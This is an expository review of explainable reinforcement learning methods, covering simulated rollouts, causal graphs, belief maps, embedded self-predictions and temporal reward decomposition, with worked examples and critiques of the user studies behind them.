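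This works only if the bonus is larger than the gap between the two Q-values. The formula that van der Waa and colleagues print instead subtracts the learned action's immediate reward from that of the user's action, which would produce a penalty whenever the user's action has the lower immediate reward.

They add values instead of forcing the agent to follow the user's plan, so the agent can still depart from the plan where that brings more reward. The rollout therefore shows how this particular agent would carry out the plan. The drawback is that the answer depends on σ, which the user never sees. With a small σ, the agent might take two steps to the right, then go up and reach the goal almost as quickly as before. With a larger σ, it could go all the way to the monster.

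Kim and colleagues take the more direct approach in TalkToAgent, using the same water-tank agent as before. A language model translates the user's question into a fixed action for a set period, a smoother or more abrupt version of the agent's actions, or a new control program. The simulator then runs the result. In one test, the water level in the first tank initially moved away from its new target, and the question was why the agent didn't do the opposite. In the simulation, doing the opposite helped the first tank but caused a worse swing in the second. However, the "opposite" policy just mirrored the agent's actions around their starting value, so the test doesn't show that a competent controller with the same aim would also do badly.

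### Subtracting the consequences

After simulating both policies, the program compares their consequences. For example, the agent's route might pass through the forest and reach the goal, while the foil route leads to the monster.

| Comparison | What remains |
|---|---|
| Agent's route minus foil route | Forest, goal |
| Foil route minus agent's route | Monster |
| Everything that differs | Forest, goal, monster |

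Van der Waa and colleagues offer the first comparison as the basic explanation and the third as a more extensive one. But the first leaves out the monster, which is the main reason to avoid the user's route. An outcome that the agent acts to prevent appears only in the foil's simulated future.

Subtracting sets also ignores quantity. If one route crossed one forest square and the other crossed eight, the subtraction would remove the forest from the comparison, even though it could account for the whole difference in reward.

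In the pilot study, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 participants pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which one in each pair helped them more to understand the agent, then what had guided their choice. Participants preferred explanations of the agent's whole strategy to explanations of a single action, and they wanted plenty of information. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that the best next move was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. Participants didn't have to predict what the agent would do, so the study doesn't show whether any of the explanations improved their understanding.

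### Videos of the second-best action

A later experiment with rollouts found that preference can be a poor guide to understanding. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) uses video instead of sentences to show what follows the agent's chosen action and what follows an alternative. Its program, COViz, makes a simulated car on a highway take its second-best action once, then lets the car's own policy drive for seven steps. A red rectangle shows where this alternative car goes as it separates from the original.

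The video shows the start of the future whose rewards are added up in the second-best action's Q-value. A competent driver can quickly undo one bad move, as with the lander that idles for one step. When Amitai and colleagues picked the moments with the largest differences in Q-value, the car quickly returned to its original path and the two futures looked almost identical. So they switched to moments where the two runs ended in states with very different values. They also suggest forcing several actions in a row, which would make the alternative more like van der Waa and colleagues' foil policy.

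Three cars learned to drive with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane. Participants had to work out which of two rewards each car prioritized, using the videos, bar charts of the car's reward components, or both. Each of the 115 participants in the first study saw one of these three types of explanation, and the 49 in the second study saw all three.

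| Explanation | Correct answers, study 1 | Correct answers, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the car driving, without explanation | 31% | Not tested |
| Videos of both futures | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination did significantly better than either explanation alone, while videos and bars did not differ significantly from each other. Amitai and colleagues describe both as better than guessing, which can only be true if participants had more than two answers to choose from.

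In the second study, 57% of participants ranked the videos first and 53% ranked the combination last, although the combination had produced the best answers. The preferences in the 2018 pilot could be equally misleading.

### A causal graph of the game

A rollout shows a sequence of events but not which events caused others. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) adds this information with a causal graph. A person draws the graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects and a label for the action involved. As the agent trains, a program fits an equation to each relationship using the agent's recorded experience.

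The main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Supply depots and barracks let the agent train a larger army, and the agent earns reward when the army destroys enemy units and buildings. One of the learned equations estimates the army's size after the agent trains marines, given the current numbers of depots and barracks.

To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward. In a long chain, it keeps only the first and last links, which give the immediate reason and the final goal. To answer "why not build barracks?", it also uses the equations to estimate when barracks would have been the right choice. In one example, the agent has one depot, and the program estimates that barracks would be the right choice with three. It therefore answers that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent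 more depots, and the goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings.

The word "causal" here refers to the game, not to the agent's decision. The graph shows how a depot can contribute to winning, and it would look the same for an agent that built depots out of habit. The goal at the end of the chain comes from the designer's reward. The procedure doesn't compare the agent's own values for depots and barracks, so "more desirable" is inferred from the agent having built a depot.

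Madumal and colleagues tested whether the model could predict their agents' actions. It predicts that an agent will take the action that corrects the largest gap between a variable's current value and the value given by its equation. These predictions were correct for up to 94.7% of actions in StarCraft II, but only 74.2% in the taxi task and about 57% for a two-legged walking robot. An explanation of the taxi agent based on this model would therefore use the wrong next action about a quarter of the time.

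Their user study tested understanding by having 120 participants watch clips of the StarCraft II agent, with 30 assigned to each type of explanation, and then predict its next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 |
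| More detailed causal graph | 10.20 |
| Variables relevant to the action | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal graph did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the list of relevant variables (p = 0.034), but the detailed graph did not. None of the explanations significantly affected trust. Participants do seem to have learned something true about the agent's behaviour, in a game where the model's own predictions were very accurate.

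The main weakness, as Madumal and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone has to supply the graph. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) also criticises the equations' poor predictions. A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), addresses the poor predictions by adding a decision tree that approximates the agent's policy, so the explanation depends more on the agent. The new method also predicts a later action that the current one makes possible, because people who explained the StarCraft II agent in their own words mostly mentioned such an action. In a study with 90 participants, these explanations did better than two earlier kinds, but the graph still had to be drawn by hand.

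### When the simulation is wrong

Following only the most probable next state can hide a serious risk. Suppose the agent walks past traps for 20 steps, with a 2% chance of slipping into one at each step. The most probable next state is always safe, so the rollout shows a safe journey, but the agent falls into a trap about one time in three. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of the 2018 method. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that one could instead keep all possible transitions and their probabilities, although the explanation would then be harder to put into a sentence.

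Van der Waa and colleagues allow for a learned model of the environment, so Ruggeri and colleagues overstate when they also object that the method requires a fully known one. But with a learned model, small errors build up, because each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. If a model has a 95% chance of being right at each step and never recovers from a mistake, it has only about a 60% chance of still being right after ten steps.

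Their alternative replaces rollouts with a separate learned prediction for each future step, such as the probability of a crash one step from now, two steps from now and so on. The probability of a crash in three steps is the average, over the possible next states, of the probability of a crash two steps later, so the program can learn each prediction from the one for one step fewer. The predictions would also distinguish an early crash from a late one, if they extend far enough.

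Some environments are too unpredictable to simulate. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2023), in *CrystalBox*, studied agents that choose the picture quality of streamed video. The results depend on future network conditions, which nobody can model well. These agents can be trained by replaying recorded conditions, but once they are in use, there is no recording of what comes next. Patel and colleagues tried several ways of sampling possible futures, found the results unsatisfactory, and instead trained a neural network on recorded runs to predict how much reward each action would bring for quality, quality changes and stalling.

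A model can also be out of date. In the earlier example, the taxi gets stuck at a new wall. If the simulator includes the wall, the rollout correctly shows the taxi driving into it until time runs out. If the transition model comes from the old map, the rollout shows a successful delivery. That forecast is wrong, but it matches the future on which the taxi's learned values are based.

### Accurate behaviour without the reason

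Even with a perfect simulator, a rollout may not explain why the agent preferred its action. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, object that the simulated consequences are not tied to the computation that produced the preference. They add that running simulations for each explanation can take a lot of resources or be impossible. Yau and colleagues argue that simulation shows how the agent behaves now, not what it learned to expect in training.

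For example, a rollout of the HRA agent that waited below the treasure in Cliffworld would show it standing there, and a foil rollout would show it stepping up and collecting the treasure. Both would be accurate, but the action it rejected would look better in every way. A programmer would learn that something was wrong with the agent, but not that an inflated value for the gold caused the problem.

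Amitai and colleagues' results fit this objection. Their participants watched accurate videos of what each car did and would have done, but identified its preferences much better when they also saw the reward values.

Simulation can provide better evidence about causes if the user changes the scene as well as the action. If a car no longer brakes when the truck ahead is removed, the truck was part of the reason for braking. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) automates such experiments. Before writing an explanation, a language model runs several tests in a driving simulator, where it can remove a vehicle, add one or make a car turn at a chosen moment. Across ten scenarios, this increased the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% for all five language models tested and improved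 predictions of the car's goal by 23% for four of them. The evaluator was another language model, so it is unclear whether people would benefit as much.

The same approach can test persistence under change, for example by running the maze agent that learned from red doors among blue ones.

### When a forecast is enough

Many users need to know what will happen, not how the agent formed its preference. A passenger wants to know whether the taxi will arrive, and an operator considering an override wants to know what each option will lead to. For them, a good simulation can be more useful than an accurate account of the agent's expectations, because those expectations may be wrong, as the stuck taxi's are.

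A forecast is less useful for preventing the agent's next failure. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) suggests running the world model backwards to help people who can't retrain an agent but may be able to change its surroundings. When a user asks why the agent didn't take a different action, the program generates an earlier state in which the agent would have taken it. In a user study, these explanations significantly improved participants' ability to identify what in the environment had caused the agent to fail.

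## Can intended outcomes be recovered after training?

A rollout shows the stuck taxi pressing against the new wall, but not the deliveries during training that gave the move north its high value. Yau and colleagues wanted an explanation that includes those deliveries. They argue that nobody can work out an agent's expected futures from its values after training, so a program has to record them while the agent learns.

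### Two paths with the same value

The argument uses a tiny task in which the agent makes two moves, each either up or down. The first move earns nothing and takes the agent to an upper or a lower square. The second move earns 2 if it repeats the first and 1 if it doesn't. Nothing is random, and rewards are not discounted.

Once the agent has learned the task, both first moves have a Q-value of 2, and the starting state also has a value of 2. This value fits "up, up" and "down, down" equally well, so Yau and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from it which path the agent expects to follow. They state as a theorem that a post-hoc explanation of this kind is impossible if a task has more than one optimal policy. This rules out, for example, predicting an agent's future from what earlier agents with similar Q-values went on to do.

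The timing of rewards disappears in the same way. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du et al., 2024) describes a drone that can collect either four coins worth 1 point each, one after another, or a treasure chest worth 4 points at the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for the coins and 3.26 for the chest. The paper's method predicts the reward at each future step. These predictions add up to the Q-value, but they can't be recovered from it.

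### What the theorem rules out

One counterexample is enough to prove the theorem that no method can always recover the expected future from values, but it doesn't show that recovery fails in every task with several optimal policies.

The argument also assumes that the explainer has only a value. With the whole Q-table and a map of the task, anyone can follow the greedy actions. In the upper square, the table gives 2 for up and 1 for down, so an agent that starts by going up will go up again. That leaves only the tie at the start, and running the agent's program shows how it breaks ties. So the theorem doesn't prevent someone with the policy and the environment from finding out what will happen. Ruggeri and colleagues trained their step-by-step predictors for a taxi policy that had already finished learning, and checked the predictions against the true outcomes. The theorem also doesn't cover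 methods that look inside the agent. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview of such methods, describes attempts to find goals and future moves in trained networks.

An agent's intended outcomes are the futures its learned values are based on. These match what will happen if the values have fully converged and the environment hasn't changed. They differ if training stopped early, if the agent's experience was unrepresentative, or if the environment has changed since training. The values are then based partly on futures that won't occur, so an accurate simulator can't reveal them.

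With a complete training log, someone could recover an agent's intended outcomes afterwards by replaying every step and reconstructing what each value was based on. Yau and colleagues avoid storing the log by building up this information during training.

### Recording visits alongside rewards

Their record is the belief map, H. For each state s and action a, H(s, a) is itself a table, with one entry for every pair of state and action that the agent might visit from then on. Each entry estimates the discounted number of visits, including the present one. The program updates H whenever it updates the Q-values:

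Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)]

Here a\* is the greedy action in the next state s′, and 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state-action pair and zeros elsewhere. The first rule adds a reward and the second adds a visit, but otherwise they are the same. The agent never uses H to choose its actions, so it learns exactly what it would have learned without H.

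Let R be the reward map, which lists the reward for every pair. If we multiply each entry of H(s, a) by the matching reward and add up the results, we should get the Q-value:

H(s, a) · R = Q(s, a)

This is the test of value consistency, and Yau and colleagues prove by induction that belief maps pass it. Before training, H and Q contain only zeros, so the equation holds. Now suppose it holds for every pair just before an update. The update changes only the entries for (s, a):

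new H(s, a) · R = (1 − α) H(s, a) · R + α [1(s, a) · R + γ H(s′, a\*) · R]

= (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a\*)]

= new Q(s, a)

The assumption lets us replace each H · R with the matching Q-value in the second line, where we also replace 1(s, a) · R with the reward r. The published proof drops γ from one line, but the result is correct. The equation therefore holds after every update, even if the agent has learned little. Yau and colleagues prove the same for Monte Carlo learning, which waits for the end of an episode and uses the rewards that followed, and for double Q-learning, which keeps two Q-tables to reduce overestimation.

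The proof requires the reward to depend only on the state and action. If the same action in the same state sometimes gave a reward of 0 and sometimes 2, no fixed reward map could reproduce every update.

The belief map is closely related to reward decomposition. If the designer gave every pair of state and action its own reward component, drQ would learn each component's value by the same rule the belief map uses, except that the visits would already be multiplied by the reward. All the map's entries assume the same next action, so the map can't combine incompatible futures the way HRA did when its agent waited forever.

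### Three trips through the two-path task

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the agent's first three trips are "up, down", "up, up" and "up, up". This is how the belief map for the first move up develops:

| After | Q-value of going up first | Visits: up from start | Visits: down from upper square | Visits: up from upper square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Trip 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
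| Trip 3 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Many more "up, up" trips | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rewards for the three kinds of visit are 0, 1 and 2. After trip 3, the map gives 0.125 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.625, which matches the Q-value. The other rows match too. The early entries are low mainly because they started at zero, so they are not probabilities.

After trip 2, the map contains "up, then down" but not "up, then up". The greedy action in the upper square is already up, because the second trip raised its value to 1, against 0.5 for down. An agent that went up first would therefore go on to earn 2. The map passes the test of value consistency because it correctly records the plan that the 0.25 is based on, but it fails on behavioural accuracy because the policy no longer follows that plan.

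With enough practice on both paths, the map for going up contains "up, up" and the map for going down contains "down, down", although both have a value of 2. The maps show what the agent expects after each first move, but not which move it will make. That depends on how its program breaks ties.

### The successor representation

Belief maps closely resemble the successor representation, which Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced to help agents learn. Dayan's idea was that states with similar futures should have similar representations, so that what an agent learns in one carries over to the other. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) gives a version for pairs of states and actions:

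M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

Q = Mw

The matrix P contains the probability of moving from each pair to each other pair in one step under a fixed policy, and its powers give the probabilities for later steps. The list w contains the expected reward of each pair. Once Q-learning has converged, the belief map is the matrix M for the greedy policy, so anyone who knows the policy and the transition probabilities can calculate it after training. Yau and colleagues add a guarantee that the map matches the learned values throughout training, even when those values are wrong.

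*Reward Bases* points out that an agent that stores M can work out new values as soon as the rewards change, because M is separate from the rewards. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) uses this property to explain how brains might get some of the flexibility of planning from simple trial-and-error learning.

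The two-path task shows the limits of this flexibility. Suppose going up from the upper square now earns 0 instead of 2. Multiplying the stored visits by the new rewards gives 0 for going up first and 2 for going down first, so an agent that used these values would immediately switch to the lower path. But the correct value of going up first is 1, because the agent could then go down from the upper square. The stored visits are still based on the old second move. They would also be wrong if someone blocked the lower path.

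*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* calls behaviour based on this representation "not fully goal-directed" because of such difficulties. Experiments have found these difficulties in people too. Such an agent would fall somewhere between a planner and an agent that acts from habit, judging by the test with the rat and the moved water.

### Why the guarantee lapses for neural networks

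If the belief map starts with random numbers, the equation is wrong from the beginning. The error E(s, a) = H(s, a) · R − Q(s, a) then follows a learning rule of its own:

E(s, a) ← (1 − α) E(s, a) + αγ E(s′, a\*)

An error that starts at zero stays at zero, as the proof shows. Any other error fades with further training if γ is below 1 or episodes reliably end. Yau and colleagues likewise say that a randomly initialised map eventually converges to the true visit counts. Starting Q alone at a high value, a common way to encourage exploration, would also make the equation temporarily fail to hold.

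In larger tasks, one neural network estimates the Q-values and another estimates the belief map. Yau and colleagues attribute the loss of the guarantee to the networks' random starting weights, but the induction step also fails, so ideal starting weights wouldn't restore the guarantee. A table update changes only the estimate for the state-action pair the agent just visited. A network update also changes the estimates for other pairs, and the two networks don't change in matching ways.

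Comparing H · R with the Q-value can't fully make up for this, because the comparison has the same ambiguity as the Q-value. In the two-path task, a faulty map for going up first might include a visit to "down from the lower square", which the agent can't reach that way, and the total would still be 2. In a table, the map is reliable because it comes from the same updates as the Q-values, and the matching totals are only a consequence of that.

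Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map from a neural network could lead people to make harmful changes to an agent or hold the wrong party responsible for an accident. They say their proofs rule out such mistakes for agents that store values in tables. The proofs do rule out mistakes about what a value is based on, but someone who treats a correct map as a forecast can still be wrong.

### A blackjack player that stops too early

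In blackjack, the player either draws another card ("hits") or stops, and loses by going over 21. Yau and colleagues used a simplified game with an endless supply of cards. The dealer's hidden hand makes the reward random, so they added separate end states for going bust, winning, tying and losing, each with a fixed reward. After 500,000 games, the map for hitting on a total of 10 showed the agent continuing until its total was high, with a peak at 20 because many cards count as 10.

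The most useful example is a second agent that learned from a small, fixed replay buffer, a store of past moves reused for training. This agent sticks too early. Unlike a well-trained agent's belief map, its map gives too much weight to going bust after a hit.

For example, suppose the buffer contains ten hits on a total of 15, and eight of them went bust. The agent's values would be based on an 80% risk of going bust. The true risk is 7 in 13, or about 54%, because any card from 7 to king takes the player over 21. In a simulation with real cards, forcing a hit would show the true risk and letting the agent play would show it sticking, but neither would show the 80%. A developer who saw that figure in the belief map would know to look at the training data.

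The developer could also find the mistake by counting outcomes in the buffer, but only if they already suspected the right moves. The map shows which expected outcomes matter for the decision in question.

### Blurred maps in cartpole and taxi

In cartpole, the agent moves a cart left or right to balance a pole. Yau and colleagues divided the positions, angles and speeds into 162 coarse states so that the values would fit in a table. The resulting belief maps were much more spread out than the paths in simulation. Yau and colleagues explain that the physics is deterministic but chaotic, so a rerun from exactly the same position gives the same path, but the agent receives only the coarse state. The map therefore averages over many situations that share a coarse state, and it can't show which of them the cart is in now.

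In the supplementary results, a cartpole agent trained with Monte Carlo learning prefers to move right in coarse state 79, while one trained with Q-learning prefers to move left. For each agent, Yau and colleagues find in the map that the preferred direction is the more stable one. Both explanations could correctly describe what the agents learned, but unless the two moves are about equally good, at least one gives a poor reason to think that the action is better. Yau and colleagues caution that an explanation for one agent may not hold for another, even after similar training.

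The taxi's maps show several routes at the start of a trip and narrow to the single shortest path as the trip goes on. Yau and colleagues describe this as the agent's intentions becoming clearer. But the taxi's environment is deterministic, so a finished greedy policy follows only one route from any state. The extra routes must come from earlier in training, when other actions had the highest value or tied for it. Someone watching the map could easily mistake them for options the taxi is still considering.

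### Subtracting one map from another

Yau and colleagues produce a contrastive explanation by subtracting the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one. In one taxi example, the difference showed two equally good routes, an instance of the ambiguity in their theorem. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi in the same state.

This helps with the earlier example of the wall, where a passenger could learn from the reward components that driving west is slower, but not why. Without discounting, the map for west is the map for north plus one visit to "drive west from this square", so subtracting the map for north leaves only that wasted move. The passenger can see that the taxi is expected to be in the same square after driving west, and can guess that something is in the way.

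Discounting makes the comparison harder to interpret. With a discount factor of 0.9, a one-step delay reduces every later entry by 10%, so the two maps differ along the whole route even though the taxi would take the same streets. Yau and colleagues give the taxi's discount factor as 1 in the paper and 0.9 in the supplement, so faint differences in their pictures are hard to interpret. They also rescale the maps to run from 0 to 1 for these comparisons, so the differences may no longer add up to the gap between the Q-values.

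Ruggeri and colleagues add that belief maps leave out time, so the maps don't show how soon the agent will visit a state, just as the lander's crash value didn't show how soon it would crash.

### Are "belief" and "intention" the right words?

A belief usually affects what its holder does, but the taxi would drive exactly as before if we deleted its belief map after training. The map does summarise the training experience that shaped the Q-values, and those determine the taxi's actions. Yau and colleagues say that they are not trying to explain the agent's internal computations. "Expectation" would be a safer word than "belief", as long as readers understand that the agent can't consult it.

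The word "intention" is harder to justify. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a formal test in which an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome from another action would make that action just as good for the agent. In one example, a robot surgeon operates to save a patient, who dies as a result. Guaranteeing that the patient would also die without surgery doesn't make withholding surgery just as good for the robot, so the robot didn't intend the death.

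A belief map doesn't distinguish the outcomes an agent intends from others it expects. The blackjack agent's map for hitting includes going bust, sometimes with a large entry, but nobody would say that the agent hits in order to go bust. Multiplying the map by the rewards shows that this outcome counts against the action, but doesn't help with outcomes that have no reward of their own, such as passing through a particular square. Two squares can have the same entry in the taxi's map even though the taxi may have to pass through one to reach its passenger, while the other just happens to be on one of several equally good routes.

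The map also doesn't show whether the agent would keep pursuing an outcome if circumstances changed. The stuck taxi's map still ends in a delivery, but that doesn't mean the taxi will look for another way to its passenger.

### Smaller maps

Size is the main practical obstacle. The taxi task has 500 states (including 100 in which the taxi never has to act) and six actions, so it has 3,000 Q-values. A full belief map needs 3,000 entries for each Q-value, or 9 million in total. Yau and colleagues say their method suits small tasks that are easy to draw. Towers and colleagues object that nobody has shown it to work in complex environments, where people most need explanations.

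Yau and colleagues suggest recording visits to human concepts instead of individual states. A chess program might then explain a move by predicting that it will lead to a pinned knight. Yau later developed this idea with hand-picked concepts, and then with a program that detects symmetries in the task without expert labels. But a map of concepts can lose value consistency. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* explains that the smaller map still gives the Q-value if the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. In a game that rewards only winning, a pinned knight earns nothing by itself, so counting pinned knights wouldn't give the value of a move.

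*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions* (Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi, 2023) keeps the connection to the Q-value by grouping possible next states into a few kinds that the user chooses. For each kind, an extra network estimates the value of the agent's action if that kind of state comes next. The networks learn from stored experience and use the original agent's values for everything after the next step.

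One test used an agent that distributes power-supply vehicles among three areas before a possible blackout. The accidents could cause more than 125,000 combinations of damage, but four networks were enough, one for each type of accident. The agent sent 15 vehicles to each area. Asked why the agent didn't send 20, 15 and 10, the system showed that this alternative would fully protect the first area but leave the third exposed to severe damage. The average of the four networks' estimates differed from the agent's Q-value by only 3.5%, although training took about five times as long.

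Tsuchiya and colleagues call their method completely post-hoc and say that the extra networks can learn after the agent is trained. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the method uses stored experience as well as the agent's values. In the experiment, though, the networks learned at the same time as the agent, and training them efficiently afterwards remains a problem for future work. The method also separates outcomes only at the next step. It can show that the agent's choice depends on a particular kind of accident happening next, but it combines all later events into a single number.

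## Can predictions of the future be built into the agent's decision?

The taxi chooses actions from its Q-values alone, so it would drive exactly the same without its belief map. Lin and colleagues designed an agent whose decisions depend on its predictions. It first predicts named features of its own future, such as how much fuel it will use, and then computes its Q-values only from those predictions.

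### Predicting things other than reward

The agent makes these predictions with general value functions. A general value function predicts how much of a chosen quantity f will accumulate, with later amounts discounted, if the agent takes an action and then follows a given policy:

Q_f(s, a) = expected value of f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

Here f₀ is the amount at the current step, f₁ the amount at the next, and so on. *What's a Good Prediction?* (2020) explains that f can be any signal available in the agent's experience. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) credits the idea to 2011 work by Sutton and colleagues.

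Several quantities from earlier sections are special cases. If f is the reward, the result is the ordinary Q-value. If f is one reward component, the result is that component's value, and if f counts visits to one state-action pair, the result is an entry in the belief map. But f can also measure something that earns no reward. If f counts collisions with walls, the prediction would be one collision for west and none for north, which could answer a passenger who wonders why the taxi didn't drive west.

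This would correctly describe the taxi's future but not explain its actions, because the taxi has never used a collision count to choose them. Lin and colleagues object for the same reason to explaining an agent by predictions that it may not consider.

### Embedded self-prediction

Their solution is the embedded self-prediction model, or ESP:

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

Q_F(s, a) is a list of predictions, one per feature, and C is a learned function that combines them into a single value. C takes only this list as input, not the state, so anything that affects the agent's choice can do so only through the predictions. The predictions describe what will happen under the agent's own greedy policy, hence the term "self-prediction".

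Reward decomposition is the simplest version, in which the features are reward components and C adds them up. A more general C allows features that carry no reward themselves. In the earlier chess example, the game rewards only winning, so a count of pinned knights couldn't give the value of a move. With ESP, the agent could learn how much a pinned knight improves its chances of winning.

Training such an agent involves a circle. To predict its fuel use, the agent needs to know what it will do later, but that depends on its Q-values, which depend on the predictions. The training program deals with this by keeping an older copy of the agent's networks:

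1. The agent acts, mostly greedily but sometimes at random, and stores each step with its reward and features.
2. The program draws a random batch of stored steps. For each one, the older copy picks the greedy action in the next state.
3. The program moves each prediction towards the feature just observed plus the older copy's discounted prediction for that next action.
4. It moves the output of C towards the reward plus the older copy's discounted Q-value for the same next action. This changes C but not the predictions.
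5. From time to time, it brings the older copy up to date.

The copy's policy stays the same between updates, so the predictions describe a fixed policy. The restriction in step 4 also matters for explanation, because if errors in the Q-value could change the predictions, training might turn the "fuel use" prediction into whatever number was most useful to C.

Lin and colleagues prove that a table-based version converges under certain conditions. Besides the usual conditions for Q-learning, the features must be rich enough that the Q-learning update gives two choices the same value whenever the program treats their predictions as identical. A taxi that predicted only collisions would fail this condition, because it would have to give the same value to every route without a collision, including those that never reach the passenger. Very small changes in the predictions also must not change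 which table entry C uses.

If these conditions hold and the program waits long enough between updates of the copy, the policy converges to the optimal one, and the predictions come as close as required to their true values under that policy. Lin and colleagues leave open whether this still holds when the copy changes at every step. Their proof doesn't cover neural networks, which they used in all their experiments.

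### Dividing a preference among predictions

Suppose the agent prefers action a to action b. Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if the contributions it assigns to the predictions add up to the whole preference:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ

Each Δ is how much one prediction differs between the two actions, and each w is a weight that converts this difference into value. If C is a weighted sum, the weights are C's own. If C is more complicated, the importance of one prediction can depend on the others, so the weights must be obtained another way.

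Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method originally developed to measure the importance of a neural network's inputs. The program moves in a straight line from the predictions for b to the predictions for a. It measures how quickly C changes with each prediction along the way and uses the average rate as that prediction's weight.

For example, suppose C multiplies two predictions, x and y. Action b has predictions (1, 1) and a value of 1, while action a has predictions (3, 2) and a value of 6, so the gain to explain is 5.

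- The rate at which xy changes with x is y. Along the line, y rises from 1 to 2, with an average of 1.5. The difference in x is 2, so x contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3.
- The rate at which xy changes with y is x, which rises from 1 to 3, with an average of 2. The difference in y is 1, so y contributes 2 × 1 = 2.

The contributions add up to 5, so the explanation is sound. Changing one prediction at a time would also give sound explanations, but they would depend on the order. If x changes first, x contributes 2 and y contributes 3, but if y changes first, x contributes 4 and y contributes 1.

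Soundness therefore applies the test of value consistency to a comparison, and many explanations can pass it. Even one that gave x all the credit would add up correctly. Integrated gradients provide a consistent rule for choosing among these explanations, but the claim that x mattered more than y depends partly on that rule. Soundness also doesn't require the predictions to be accurate.

### What the explanations revealed

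Lin and colleagues compared ESP with two ordinary deep Q-learning agents, training each ten times from scratch. On Lunar Lander and cartpole, the agents' final scores were statistically indistinguishable, and all reached peak performance after about the same amount of experience.

The third task was Tug of War, a game built on StarCraft II in which two players buy buildings that send troops down two lanes towards the enemy's bases. An agent can have thousands of actions to choose from, and it earns a reward only for winning. An ESP agent that predicted 17 features, mostly the damage each type of unit would do to each base, won nearly 100% of its games against the opponent it trained with. An ordinary agent whose network had the same 17-number bottleneck, but no named features to predict, consistently failed to learn. With a bottleneck of 131 numbers, the ordinary agent learned, but more slowly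 than ESP.

The predictions were also mostly accurate. Lin and colleagues compared them with simulated futures and found that the average error was small by the end of training in all three tasks. Exceptions included an agent with 131 features that predicted negative numbers of surviving troops.

In one Lunar Lander example, the spacecraft was falling fast and turning clockwise. The agent preferred the main engine to the left engine mainly because of its predictions about speed and landing, and the predicted difference in landing alone was enough to explain the preference. The left engine would have made the dangerous rotation worse. Crashing had contributed little to the lander's choices in the earlier study of reward decomposition, but here a wrong move was harder to undo.

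The more useful examples exposed mistakes. A cartpole agent near the right-hand end of its track pushed left, and the explanation correctly gave the cart's position as the reason. Lin and colleagues then placed the cart near the left-hand end. The agent pushed left again, towards the edge, and the explanation gave the pole's angle as the reason. The agent hadn't learned how important the left boundary was, presumably because it had rarely been there in training.

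In a game of Tug of War against an unfamiliar opponent, the agent faced a large attack in the bottom lane. It had 1,500 minerals to spend, enough to defend itself, but it bought a single building and lost. According to the explanation, it chose this mainly because of damage it expected to do later in the top lane. The agent did predict that buying more buildings would protect the bottom base, but it gave this too little weight. Lin and colleagues found that the agent's training opponent had probably never beaten it with such an attack, and they suggest training against more varied opponents.

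A rollout would have shown the defeat but not the overvalued plan for the other lane. However, Lin and colleagues chose these examples themselves and didn't run a user study, so it is unclear how often the explanations would reveal a flaw or whether other people would notice it.

### When will the reward arrive?

All these predictions are totals, so they still don't show when anything will happen. Towers and colleagues address this with temporal reward decomposition, in which the agent predicts the reward at each coming step. Suppose one action earns 8.1 immediately and another earns 10 in two steps' time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second reward is also worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, so the Q-values are equal, but the separate predictions are not:

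| Action | Now | In one step | In two steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The network has one output for each of the next N steps and another for everything later. It learns by shifting predictions along the row. One step after the second action, the reward of 10 is only one step away, so the row at that point is 0, 9, 0. The program multiplies these numbers by 0.9, moves them one position to the right, and puts the reward just received in the first position. This gives 0, 0, 8.1. When Towers and colleagues trained a network only on the total, it didn't learn the correct separate rewards. This is unsurprising because both rows in the table have the same total.

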